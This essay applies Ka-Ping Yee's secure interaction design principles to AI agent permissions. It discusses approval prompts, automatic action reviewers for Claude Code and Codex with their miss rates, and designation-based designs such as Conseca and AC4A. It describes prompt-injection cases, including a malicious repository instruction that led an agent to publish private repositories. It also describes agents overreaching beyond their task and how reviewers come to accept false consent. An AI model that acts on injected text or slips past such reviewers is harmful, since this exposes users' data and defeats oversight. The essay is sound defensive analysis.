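# Ka-Ping Yee's principles of secure interaction design and the permissions of AI agents

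## Yee's model of security and the ten principles

Secure interaction design is the study of how an interface can keep what programs do in line with what their user expects. Ka-Ping Yee (2002) proposed ten principles for it in *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems*. Yee illustrates what goes wrong without them with two e-mail viruses, Melissa (1999) and Love Letter (2000). Smith (2003) reports in *Humans in the Loop* that Yee pointed out at a 2003 workshop that both viruses worked without exploiting a software error. The system software followed its specification, and the viruses exploited the difference between what it did and what users expected it to do.

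The Love Letter worm arrived as an email attachment. *Secure Interaction Design* (Yee, 2004) says it spread because people did not know that trying to view the attachment would damage their files and send the worm onward. They had little chance to know, because on Windows and Mac OS at the time, the same double-click opened documents and launched programs. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) explains this, and adds that a launched program got complete access to the user's account. Users had no way to tell the computer that they only wanted to read the attachment. Testing the mail program against its specification would have found no errors.

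An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools on a user's behalf. It poses the same problem when it runs with the user's full access. Even if every tool works as specified, the agent may send or delete something the user never imagined it could access.

### The actor-ability state

Simson Garfinkel and Gene Spafford, in a textbook on Unix security, call a computer secure if its owner can depend on it to behave as expected. Yee turned this into a condition that one can check: a system is secure from a given user's perspective if each actor can do only what the user believes that actor can do. Weinhold (2007) quotes this definition in slides with the same title as Yee's paper, *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems*.

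An actor is anything the user sees as acting by itself, such as an application or another person. Actors act on objects, such as files and records. The division draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how people predict behavior. They predict a file's behavior much as they predict a stone's, an application's from what it was designed to do, and another person's from what that person wants. The user agent, Yee's term for the trusted software that serves the user and constrains other programs, stands between the user and the other actors. It is the operating system's shell on a local machine and the browser on the internet.

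The user's beliefs about who can do what make up the actor-ability state. Call the user A₀ and the other actors A₁ to Aₙ. For each actor Aᵢ, let Pᵢ be the set of things the user believes that actor can do, and Rᵢ the set of things it really can do. The state is the list of pairs (A₀, P₀), (A₁, P₁), …, (Aₙ, Pₙ). It contains beliefs only; the R sets belong to the machine. Weinhold gives the name "no-surprise condition" to what Yee requires of the two:

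- P₀ ⊆ R₀: whatever users believe they can do, they really can do.
- Rᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ for every other actor: whatever the actor can really do, the user believes it can do.

The two conditions run in opposite directions because a different mistake is dangerous in each case. Users who overestimate their own powers may rely on a safeguard that does not exist. With a program, the danger is that users underestimate its powers. The opposite errors are inconvenient, and the definition does not cover them.

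Take a user who connects an agent to a mailbox and thinks of it as something that reads messages and prepares replies. The access it received covers more:

- P₁ = {read, draft}
- R₁ = {read, draft, send, delete}

R₁ is not a subset of P₁, and the extra abilities, {send, delete}, are the ones that can surprise the user. The designer can either reduce R₁ to {read, draft} or make the user aware of the extra abilities, which expands P₁ to match R₁. If the agent could only read, R₁ would be {read}, and the user would be disappointed but safe. Suppose the user also believes that removing the agent's app from a phone cuts off its access, but the credential stays valid on a server. P₀ then contains "disconnect the agent by removing the app" and R₀ does not, so the condition on the user's own abilities also fails.

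This definition of security is weaker than it looks. Any computer meets it if the user believes that every program can do everything, because Pᵢ then contains every action in Rᵢ. The definition also permits harm inside Pᵢ. If the user knows that the mail agent can send files, and the agent sends the wrong file to the wrong person, the definition is still met. Overreach, an agent's action that goes beyond the task the user gave it, can therefore happen on a system that is secure by Yee's definition. In *Aligning Security and Usability*, Yee supplied part of what is missing by adding the set of actions that the user would find acceptable in the situation. Good design keeps the set of allowed actions close to this set as well.

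*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates whether a policy expresses the delegation the user intended from whether execution respects the policy. Yee's condition instead compares the final result with the user's belief, so a policy that a machine enforces perfectly still fails if the user has misread it.

Yee's 2004 account leaves out authentication (how the computer knows who the user is) and conflict between the parties that the system serves. Yee wrote that no interface can serve both music distributors and listeners when the distributors want copying restrictions that the listeners find unreasonable. Smith records the same worry from the 2003 workshop, where some participants wondered how a design could align security with usability when an employee, a company and the law have different requirements for the same machine.

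### The ten principles

The table groups the principles by what they do for the user. In 2004, Yee grouped them slightly differently, setting the path of least resistance and appropriate boundaries apart as general principles.

| Purpose | Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Granting authority | Path of least resistance | The most natural way to do a task is also the safest. |
| | Appropriate boundaries | The interface separates things and actions where the difference matters to the user. |
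| | Explicit authorization | Another actor gains the user's authority only through an act that the user understands as granting it. |
| Knowing and withdrawing it | Visibility | The user can easily review who holds what authority. |
| | Revocability | The user can easily take authority back, wherever that is possible. |
| | Expected ability | The interface never suggests a power that the user lacks. |
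| Communicating reliably | Trusted path | Nobody can fake or corrupt the channel between the user and the software that manages authority. |
| | Identifiability | The same thing always looks the same, and different things look different. |
| | Expressiveness | The user can state a safe policy in terms that fit the user's goals. |
| | Clarity | The user can see what an act will do to authority before it takes effect. |

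Yee called the third principle "explicit authority" in the 2002 technical report and "explicit authorization" in the list printed with *Aligning Security and Usability*. H-BRS's *Explicit Authority* (2016), an entry in a German university's repository of usable-security principles, keeps the older name and lists the newer one as a synonym. Weinhold uses the newer name in summarizing the 2002 paper, so the change may date from the paper's conference version. The newer name fits better because the principle governs the act of granting authority.

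Four of the ten follow from the set conditions. Suppose both conditions hold at some moment, and consider what could break them afterwards.

A program's real abilities might grow without the user noticing, so that Rᵢ gains an element and Pᵢ does not. Explicit authorization prevents this. If Rᵢ can grow only through an act that the user understands as a grant, then Pᵢ gains each new element at the same time, and Rᵢ remains a subset of Pᵢ after any number of grants.

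The condition can also fail because the user forgets. Someone who connected a calendar tool in March may not remember it by October, so Pᵢ has shrunk while Rᵢ has stayed the same. Visibility lets the user correct Pᵢ. It matters even more for an actor the user has never heard of, because the believed abilities of such an actor are the empty set, and anything it can do violates the condition.

Revocability lets the user remove abilities from Rᵢ. Removing an ability can never break Rᵢ ⊆ Pᵢ, so it is always safe in this sense, although it does not undo what the program has already done. Weinhold lists three reasons to revoke an ability: the user granted it by accident, the user misjudged what the program was, or someone found a security bug. Without revocation, users who discover that a program has an ability they did not expect can only accept it.

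The principle of expected ability restates P₀ ⊆ R₀, the condition that users can do everything they believe they can do, as advice to designers. In Weinhold's two examples, a user grants access believing they can revoke it later, or stores private records believing they can delete them later. If the belief is false, the decision was already unsafe when the user made it.

The other six principles follow less directly from the set conditions. Most of them protect an assumption behind those conditions, that the system represents the same actors and actions that the user has in mind. For instance, an application may start several helper processes, and Weinhold asks whether the user must authorize each one. Under the principle of appropriate boundaries, the user need not, because the user cares about the application. The Windows login is an example of a trusted path. The user presses Ctrl-Alt-Delete,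 which ordinary programs cannot intercept, and so knows that the password box is genuine.

Identifiability drew the sharpest objection. On C2 Wiki's *Capability User Interface*, a page where programmers discussed the list, an anonymous contributor called the principle "categorically impossible" because cryptography can prove to a machine that two agents are distinct, but nobody can convey that proof to a person in a natural way. A reply signed by Yee said that different names or icons are enough, and that desktops already prevent two files from having the same name. This answer works when one system assigns the names, but it is weaker when strangers choose them. Yee's own 2004 article gives a counterexample, a fraudulent site whose address replaced the last letter of PayPal's name with an "i", and no software could determine which of the two sites the user had meant to visit.

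The principles can also conflict. Weinhold closed the Dresden session by asking how visibility could avoid violating the path of least resistance, since reviewing a list of grants adds work to the task the user came to do.

The evidence offered for Yee's ten principles in 2004 was modest. CapDesk, an experimental desktop, met all but two of them, lacking visibility and revocability. Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs that confined Windows applications, had 24 users, 20 of whom found it comfortable enough for daily work. This is evidence that people will put up with such a system, but testing Yee's definition of security would require asking users what they think each program can do and comparing their answers with what it can do. Yee recommended usability studies of this kind, but the reported results for the two prototypes don't include one. Yee reworded the principles for a book chapter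 in 2005, turning the path of least resistance into advice to match the most comfortable way of doing a task with the least granting of authority, and wrote there that the guidelines "are not experimentally proven".

### Least privilege, permission and authority

H-BRS calls Yee's principle of explicit authorization a direct descendant of the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in a 1975 survey of ways to protect information in computers. Least privilege means that a program gets only the authority its task needs. According to H-BRS, programs will more often end up with that minimum if someone has to grant each authority explicitly. If programs receive authority by default, the user must find and switch off a potentially unlimited set of silent grants before the system is safe.

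*Design Principles* (2002), a textbook chapter, observes that most systems lack permissions fine enough to apply the rule exactly. In its example, Unix applies no access controls to the administrator account, so a person who holds the account to make backups can also delete every file.

Yee also drew on the capability-security community, a group of operating-system and language designers. In their systems, a program can use a thing only if it holds an unforgeable reference that both names the thing and carries the right to use it. In the 2004 acknowledgments, Yee thanks members of this community, including Mark S. Miller, Marc Stiegler and Tyler Close, and says that many of the ideas originated in discussions with them. The 2002 bibliography already lists the capability systems KeyKOS and EROS. *The Structure of Authority* (2005), from the same community, explains why least privilege so often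 fails in practice. Programmers grant excess authority so that their software will work, and people who handle security as a separate concern cannot know what the least authority would be, because that becomes clear only when someone makes a request.

The same community insists on distinguishing permission from authority, and the distinction matters for reading Yee's sets. Permission is access as recorded in the settings of a security mechanism. Authority is the power to make something happen, by whatever route. For example, a mail agent may have no permission to open the company's file store but be able to write to an assistant program that has that permission and answers requests by attaching files. The mail agent then has authority over the files without permission to open them, even though each permission in such a chain can look harmless by itself. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*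 (2026) describes how an agent without access to sensitive data may be able to approve someone else's access, and how an agent's reach may depend on other agents that it can influence.

Yee's condition is therefore meaningful only if Rᵢ is a set of authorities. A settings page that accurately lists an agent's permissions can still leave the user with a Pᵢ that is far too small.

Even the direct permissions are often broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a common setup in which a user connects an agent to a code-hosting service with a classic access token, a credential that stands in for a password. A token with the usual repository scope gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on all the repositories open to the user, who may have wanted only a summary of one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety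 Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to limit an agent's capabilities to the minimum for its current task, adjust them as the task evolves, and require explicit authorization for any escalation. Yee's principle also requires that the person giving authorization understand that they are granting authority.

In 2004 Yee named two strategies for closing the gap between what a program is allowed to do and what its user finds acceptable. Security by admonition gives the program broad authority and protects the user with warnings and requests for confirmation. The computer lacks information about what the user finds acceptable, so deciding when to prompt is guesswork. Some prompts will be pointless, which teaches people to dismiss them. Security by designation starts the program with very little authority. When the user selects an object or action, that selection also grants the authority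 needed for it. For example, attaching a file to an e-mail also gives the recipient the right to read it, without a separate step. Yee advised designation wherever feasible and accepted admonition as the fallback, for example where the available permissions are too coarse to express what the user wants.

### The AI agent as servant and as suspect

An AI agent resembles Yee's user agent in that it takes instructions from the user, operates other software on the user's behalf and reports back. In ChatGPT's agent mode, however, the language model controls a remote browser, so the AI agent takes the user's place and operates the user agent itself. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined this product in May and June 2026 and found no way to define permissions for the browser.

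The resemblance is misleading because a browser can display the words on a page without acting on them, which is partly why people can trust it. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words, and Michael and Roesner write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, in which they place text in a page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a report of a malicious instruction in a public code repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The case is close to Love Letter, because desktops in 2000 used the same double-click to view a file and to run it, and an AI agent's reading of a text can likewise lead it to carry out instructions in the text.

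Problems can also arise without an attacker. The same paper reports a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of them chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. An agent that makes such choices cannot be relied on to keep itself to least privilege.

Designers of permission systems for agents have mostly accepted this. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 such systems. Six state no threat model. Most of the others treat the user's own agent as the adversary because it is fallible and open to injection, without assuming that it is malicious. In Yee's terms, they place the agent among the actors A₁ to Aₙ, and something other than the agent has to limit its Rᵢ.

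In Yee's model, a program can be both an actor and a user agent, because user agents can be nested. A browser is an actor to the operating system beneath it and a user agent to the pages it displays. Similarly, an AI agent that hands work to other agents is itself constrained and also constrains those agents. But it can constrain them only as reliably as it can tell its user's words from a stranger's. Applied to agents, the trusted path principle therefore requires the software that records, shows and withdraws grants to sit outside the language model. If the user types an approval into the chat and the agent passes it on, the approval goes through the language model, which an attacker may already be manipulating.

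## Approval prompts and the path of least resistance

An approval prompt is a request that the user allow or deny an action the agent is about to take. In Yee's terms it is security by admonition, since the agent already has the means to act and only a question stands in its way. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, and the agent decides to run a shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes. The approval then takes five steps:

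1. The model writes the command it wants to run.
2. The harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its actions, holds the command back.
3. The harness shows the user a description.
4. The user allows the command once, allows all such commands from now on, or denies it.
5. The harness runs an allowed command and passes the result to the model.

Several of Yee's ten principles apply to particular steps, although Yee was not writing about AI agents. The path of least resistance matters at step 4. Allowing the command takes one keypress and lets the work continue, while denying it stalls the task and may require the user to explain what to do instead. Over a whole day, the easiest choice is to allow all commands of that kind from then on, because this also removes later prompts. The easiest answer therefore grants the most authority, which is the reverse of what Yee asked for.

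Clarity matters at step 3, where the user should see what approving the request will do. Most prompts show the command and leave the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. A short command can be as hard to understand as a long one. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

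Trusted path and identifiability depend on who writes the description in an approval prompt and who displays it. When the agent asks for confirmation in the chat, the model does both. When the harness displays a separate box, the user can tell that the question is genuine, but the model may still have written the explanation inside it, and that explanation can mislead. Shell commands also do poorly on identifiability because the same short line can run a harmless script one day and a destructive one the next.

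### Why people stop reading prompts

Yee argued in 2004 that a prompt presents a security decision at the worst moment, when the user is busy with something else. The program starts the exchange, so the user may not know why it needs the authority. *Aligning Security and Usability* gives the example of Microsoft Outlook, which warned about viruses whenever someone opened an attachment and offered to open the file now or save it to disk. People who saved it would presumably open it later anyway, so the warning distracted them and changed little. Where designers cannot avoid admonition, Yee advised them to "inform, not interrupt", such as by showing a website's name beside a form while the user fills it in.

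Two browser dialogs from the 1990s show how little information a prompt can give the person answering it. Internet Explorer asked users before installing an ActiveX control, a small program supplied by a web page. The dialog named the company that had signed the control, but the signature didn't limit what the control could do, and approving it gave it the full powers of the user's account. Netscape's dialog for Java applets was clearer because it listed the powers the applet requested and rated their risk. Users still had to work out why a web page needed to write to their files, and they could tick a box that made their answer permanent.

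Browser developers have since reached the same conclusion as Yee. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from the open-source project behind Chrome, quotes Yee's definition of security and argues against using prompts as the standard remedy. Websites often ask for permission as soon as a visitor arrives, before the request can make sense. The prompts also name technical capabilities, while people think about what they will be able to do. Chromium accepts prompts when users can judge whether the capability is useful to them, its possible abuse is obvious, and they can easily see when it is in use. Requests for the camera or location meet these conditions reasonably well. For agents, the same test would favor prompts about sending a particular message to a particular person and would count against most prompts about shell commands.

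A survey of 107 software practitioners about coding agents' permission requests fits this pattern (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Let the Agent Do It?*). Just under half said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true share who read requests carefully may be lower, and the other two shares higher.

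Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so knowing the risk does not seem to be enough to keep people reviewing actions closely.

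*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses records of behavior rather than self-reports, though it covers code review, not permission prompts. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. The shift may partly reflect reviewers learning that the agents' code was usually sound, but that would not make a rare bad change easier to catch.

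### The evidence from Claude Code

The largest body of data on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every command or file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone is weak evidence of careless approval, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

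The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits before starting a task. A plan describes the work in terms that the user cares about, in line with Yee's principle of appropriate boundaries. But users also reject plans because they want a different solution, so the figure shows that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They used Claude Code in an environment prepared for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic reviewer, a second model that decides whether an agent's proposed action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands,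 or 89%.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention as approvals accumulate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. About five in six of the testers who saw the command early also approved it, before fatigue had much time to build up.

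The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. A developer whose production database is at stake might read more closely, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the dangerous commands were blatant, which would tend to raise the figure. The experiment supports a claim about people who click through prompts in a long session, but it does not estimate what an expert would catch when reviewing one important command.

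Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. Because the work was real, this comparison addresses the missing stakes, but users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task.

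Many users had already stopped answering prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules allowed every command in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A fair evaluation would therefore compare the automatic reviewer with people who never see a prompt as well as those who do.

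### How an automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic introduced its reviewer on 24 March 2026 as part of auto mode, which it presents in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) as a safer alternative to skipping permission checks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, except in a configuration for US health data. Sessions that other programs start still begin with manual approval.

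Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions are reviewed and how. Reading and searching files need no review, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons through the decision.

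The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent has proposed or taken. The harness removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain a prompt injection. A separate scanner checks that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks suspicious. Removing all this can also hide evidence the reviewer needs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

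Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user approves it. A request to clean up old branches, for example, does not authorize the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

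| Test material | Cases | Error counted | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach from real sessions | 52 | Overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Leak allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes nearly all of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In August, Anthropic reported that the safety company Apollo Research had attacked the reviewer with synthetic cases, and that changes made in response had cut its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. The 7% does not replace the 17%, which was measured on real cases.

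OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its use inside the company with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent can affect, and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720. In synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it and that it does not review what an agent does inside the sandbox.

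### A guess in place of a grant

An automatic reviewer is a clear improvement under the principle of the path of least resistance. Previously, the easiest options for users were to approve everything or turn the prompts off. Now users who do nothing get a check that stopped most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

Explicit authorization is harder to satisfy. Yee objected to admonition because the computer does not know what the user finds acceptable and must guess, with errors in both directions. A language model guesses better than a fixed rule because it can use the user's own words, but it is still guessing. As Yee's argument would predict, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but then accepted something in the conversation as consent that did not cover the action. For instance, the reviewer took a user's request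 to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's recorded history.

The set conditions require the agent's real abilities, Rᵢ, to stay within the abilities the user believes it has, Pᵢ. An agent under automatic review can do whatever the reviewer lets through, and no user can list that in advance. The condition therefore holds only if the user assumes that the agent may do almost anything its tools allow.

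The best reply is that the prompts were not producing explicit grants either, because a user who presses a key by reflex after 50 prompts hardly understands it as a grant. Salerno and colleagues cite a 113-person comparison of permission designs in which people had themselves approved most of the overreach. This reply is convincing for routine commands but weaker for rare and irreversible actions, where a single clear question might get a considered answer. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

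The later version of Claude Code partly reflects this difference. The reviewer is never allowed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must take an explicit action, either leaving auto mode or running the command personally. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Approving an effect instead of a command

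If people are to answer fewer prompts, the remaining ones must be worth reading. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose in *Approve What, Exactly?* that a compromised agent must be unable to produce an approval, and that an approval must cover exactly the action that runs. Similarly, European payment rules already require the code that confirms an online payment to be valid only for the amount and payee shown to the customer.

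In one design, a gateway on a separate machine receives the agent's proposed action and converts it into a standard record of the action's effect, such as the recipients and content of an e-mail. The gateway generates the approval card from this record and puts any explanation by the agent in a box marked as untrusted. The user's phone then signs a fingerprint of the record, and the gateway runs only the action it has stored. In Yee's terms, the gateway provides the trusted path, and requiring different effects to produce different cards provides identifiability.

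Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models, rather than people, act as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the gateway's card instead. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The results show that the card contains the information needed for a good decision, but a tired person may not use it.

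An exact description of one action can still leave out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send the auditor a file. The request shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, but not that the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

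Their interface uses a record of which files the agent made from which others, and this record does not rely on the agent's own account. The prompt quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and states that the action would send the auditor an attachment made from raw invoice rows. The user can open the recorded steps behind that statement. The interface gives no verdict, so the user still has to judge whether the action would break the restriction.

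Hossain and colleagues tested it with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Every participant judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
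| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log was a 7.9-point reduction, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved seven of 30 requests with each interface.

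Even with the best version, participants let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests, under conditions that made it easier to stay attentive. Half the requests were harmful and each session lasted about 20 minutes, whereas a real user may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a bad one. The median decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the short description. At that rate, 100 approvals would take 55 minutes, so such prompts are practical only if some other mechanism approves or blocks most of the agent's actions first.

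## Deriving an agent's authority from the user's request

The user has usually already said what they want before an approval prompt appears. Security by designation derives the authority from that earlier act. The designer first finds the act by which the user specifies the action. If it takes place inside the program that needs the authority, the designer moves it into software the user trusts, which then passes the program the user's choice together with the authority.

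Opening a file is the standard example. On an ordinary desktop, a word processor runs with the user's full access, so it could read every file on the disk even though the user picks only one. Under designation, it starts with no access to the user's files. When the user clicks "Open", the operating system displays a file chooser that the word processor cannot see or control. The user picks a letter, and the system gives the word processor access to that letter alone. This takes the same number of clicks as on an ordinary desktop. In terms of Yee's sets, the program's real abilities grow by one file, and the user knows which file because they just chose it.

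CapDesk, the experimental desktop that Yee discussed in 2004, was an early prototype of this design. Its developers called the trusted chooser a "powerbox". A malicious application could damage the files the user had opened with it, but could not search the disk for others.

### From a click to a sentence

Suppose a user tells an agent to "send Priya the March invoice". The address book contains Priya Shah and Priya Nair, who work for different clients. The invoice folder contains three files for March: a draft and a final version for Shah's company, and one invoice for Nair's. The user wants to send the final version to Shah, which is one of six possible combinations of recipient and file.

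A click on a file identifies one object, but a written request to send someone a file must be interpreted to determine which person and file the user means. With an AI agent, the component that interprets the request is also the one that the permission should constrain. If the agent reads a malicious e-mail before it decides what the request permits, the attacker can influence the limits on the agent as well as its actions.

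| Source of authority | What the agent can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full mailbox token | Read, send and delete any message, until someone revokes the token | A mistake or an injected instruction can affect the whole mailbox |
| Permission derived from the sentence | Send a March invoice to a Priya | The permission covers all six messages, or only a wrong one |
| Picker for file and recipient | Send the chosen file to the chosen person, once | The user clicks on the wrong entry |

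Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent fixed credentials for every tool its role might need.

Yee's method, applied to the invoice, would produce the picker, a window that the mail software, not the agent, opens to list both Priyas with their companies and the three files with their dates. The user selects one Priya and one file, and the mail software gives the agent permission to send that file to that address once. The agent does not need to read the address book or the folder, so a prompt injection hidden in another invoice never reaches it. The agent can still make mistakes in the message it writes to accompany the file.

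The picker takes two clicks and requires the user to be present. A designer might save the clicks by having the agent preselect the most likely entries. The picker would then be another approval prompt, because the user would only be confirming the agent's guess.

Some requests also delegate the choice of what to act on. If a user asks an agent to answer any urgent e-mail, picking out the messages by hand would mean doing much of the work. For such requests, the agent's authority has to come from an interpretation of the user's words.

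### Letting a model interpret the request

One way to protect the interpretation of a user's request is to finish it before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a prototype called Conseca that does this. For each request, a separate language model writes a policy based on the request, descriptions of the available tools, and context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as e-mail addresses and file names. The model does not receive the contents of messages or files. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy, so nothing the agent reads later can expand the agent's permissions.

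In their worked example, a user named Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work e-mail and respond to anything urgent. The generated policy forbids deleting messages. It allows sending a message if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work.com address, and the subject contains "urgent". The code enforces this policy exactly as written, including its mistakes. According to the policy's explanation, recipients must be on Alice's list of work contacts, but the rule checks only the domain. The agent also writes the subject line, so it can meet the last condition by adding "urgent".

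For the invoice, the policy model would be given both Priyas and all three file names. It could allow all six combinations of recipient and file, or choose one and risk choosing wrongly. An e-mail in which Shah asked for the invoice might settle the question, but the model cannot read it because e-mails are untrusted. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation of their design. It is clearest when a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's e-mail, since nobody can tell which actions to allow without reading the e-mail. The other limitation they name is that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences and the task's requirements.

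Trusted context can also be less trustworthy than it seems. The prototype trusts file names, but people often save attachments under the name the sender chose. A stranger's text could then reach the policy model through a file name.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried the prototype on 20 invented tasks, using the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 12 tasks with generated policies, 14 with no policy, and none under a fixed policy that blocked every change. They also planted an e-mail telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort e-mail. With generated policies, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent e-mails. That request gives authority to whoever writes an urgent e-mail. Because the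 test used a single planted message, it provides little evidence of how the system would handle a determined attacker.

Another approach is to show the user how their request has been interpreted before the permission takes effect. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a framework of the same name in which each application describes its contents as a tree, such as a calendar divided into years, months and days. A permission combines part of the tree with an action. If the user types that the agent may look at July's calendar, a model turns this into permission to read July 2026. The user can correct the permission before adding it.

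When the agent tries to use a tool, code supplied by the application works out which resources the call needs. AC4A subtracts the resources that the user has granted for the same action, and the call goes ahead only if nothing is left. For example:

- The agent wants to read {June, July}.
- The user has granted permission to read {June}.
- {July} remains, so AC4A blocks the call.

Permission for one action does not cover another. In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with permission to read the June calendar could not add an event on 29 June.

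Showing the permission first follows Yee's principle of clarity, and a user who sees "Priya Nair" in it has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a game and the flight booking but did not test it with users, so it is not known how often people would catch a wrong permission. The way people answer approval prompts gives reason to doubt that they would do so reliably.

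Errors can also enter after the review. If a calendar's code reports that a call needs only January's data, but the call reads until mid-February, AC4A gives the agent access to two weeks that the user never granted. On web pages, the agent can still see anything that nobody has assigned to a resource.

Sharma and Grossman do not discuss a further difficulty with the invoice example. The user might grant permission to read the final invoice and to write to Shah. Unless the mail application treats the file and recipient as a single resource, nothing ties the two permissions together. If the agent still has permission from an earlier task to read Nair's invoice, it could then send that invoice to Shah. Permissions in AC4A last until someone removes them, so such combinations become more likely over time.

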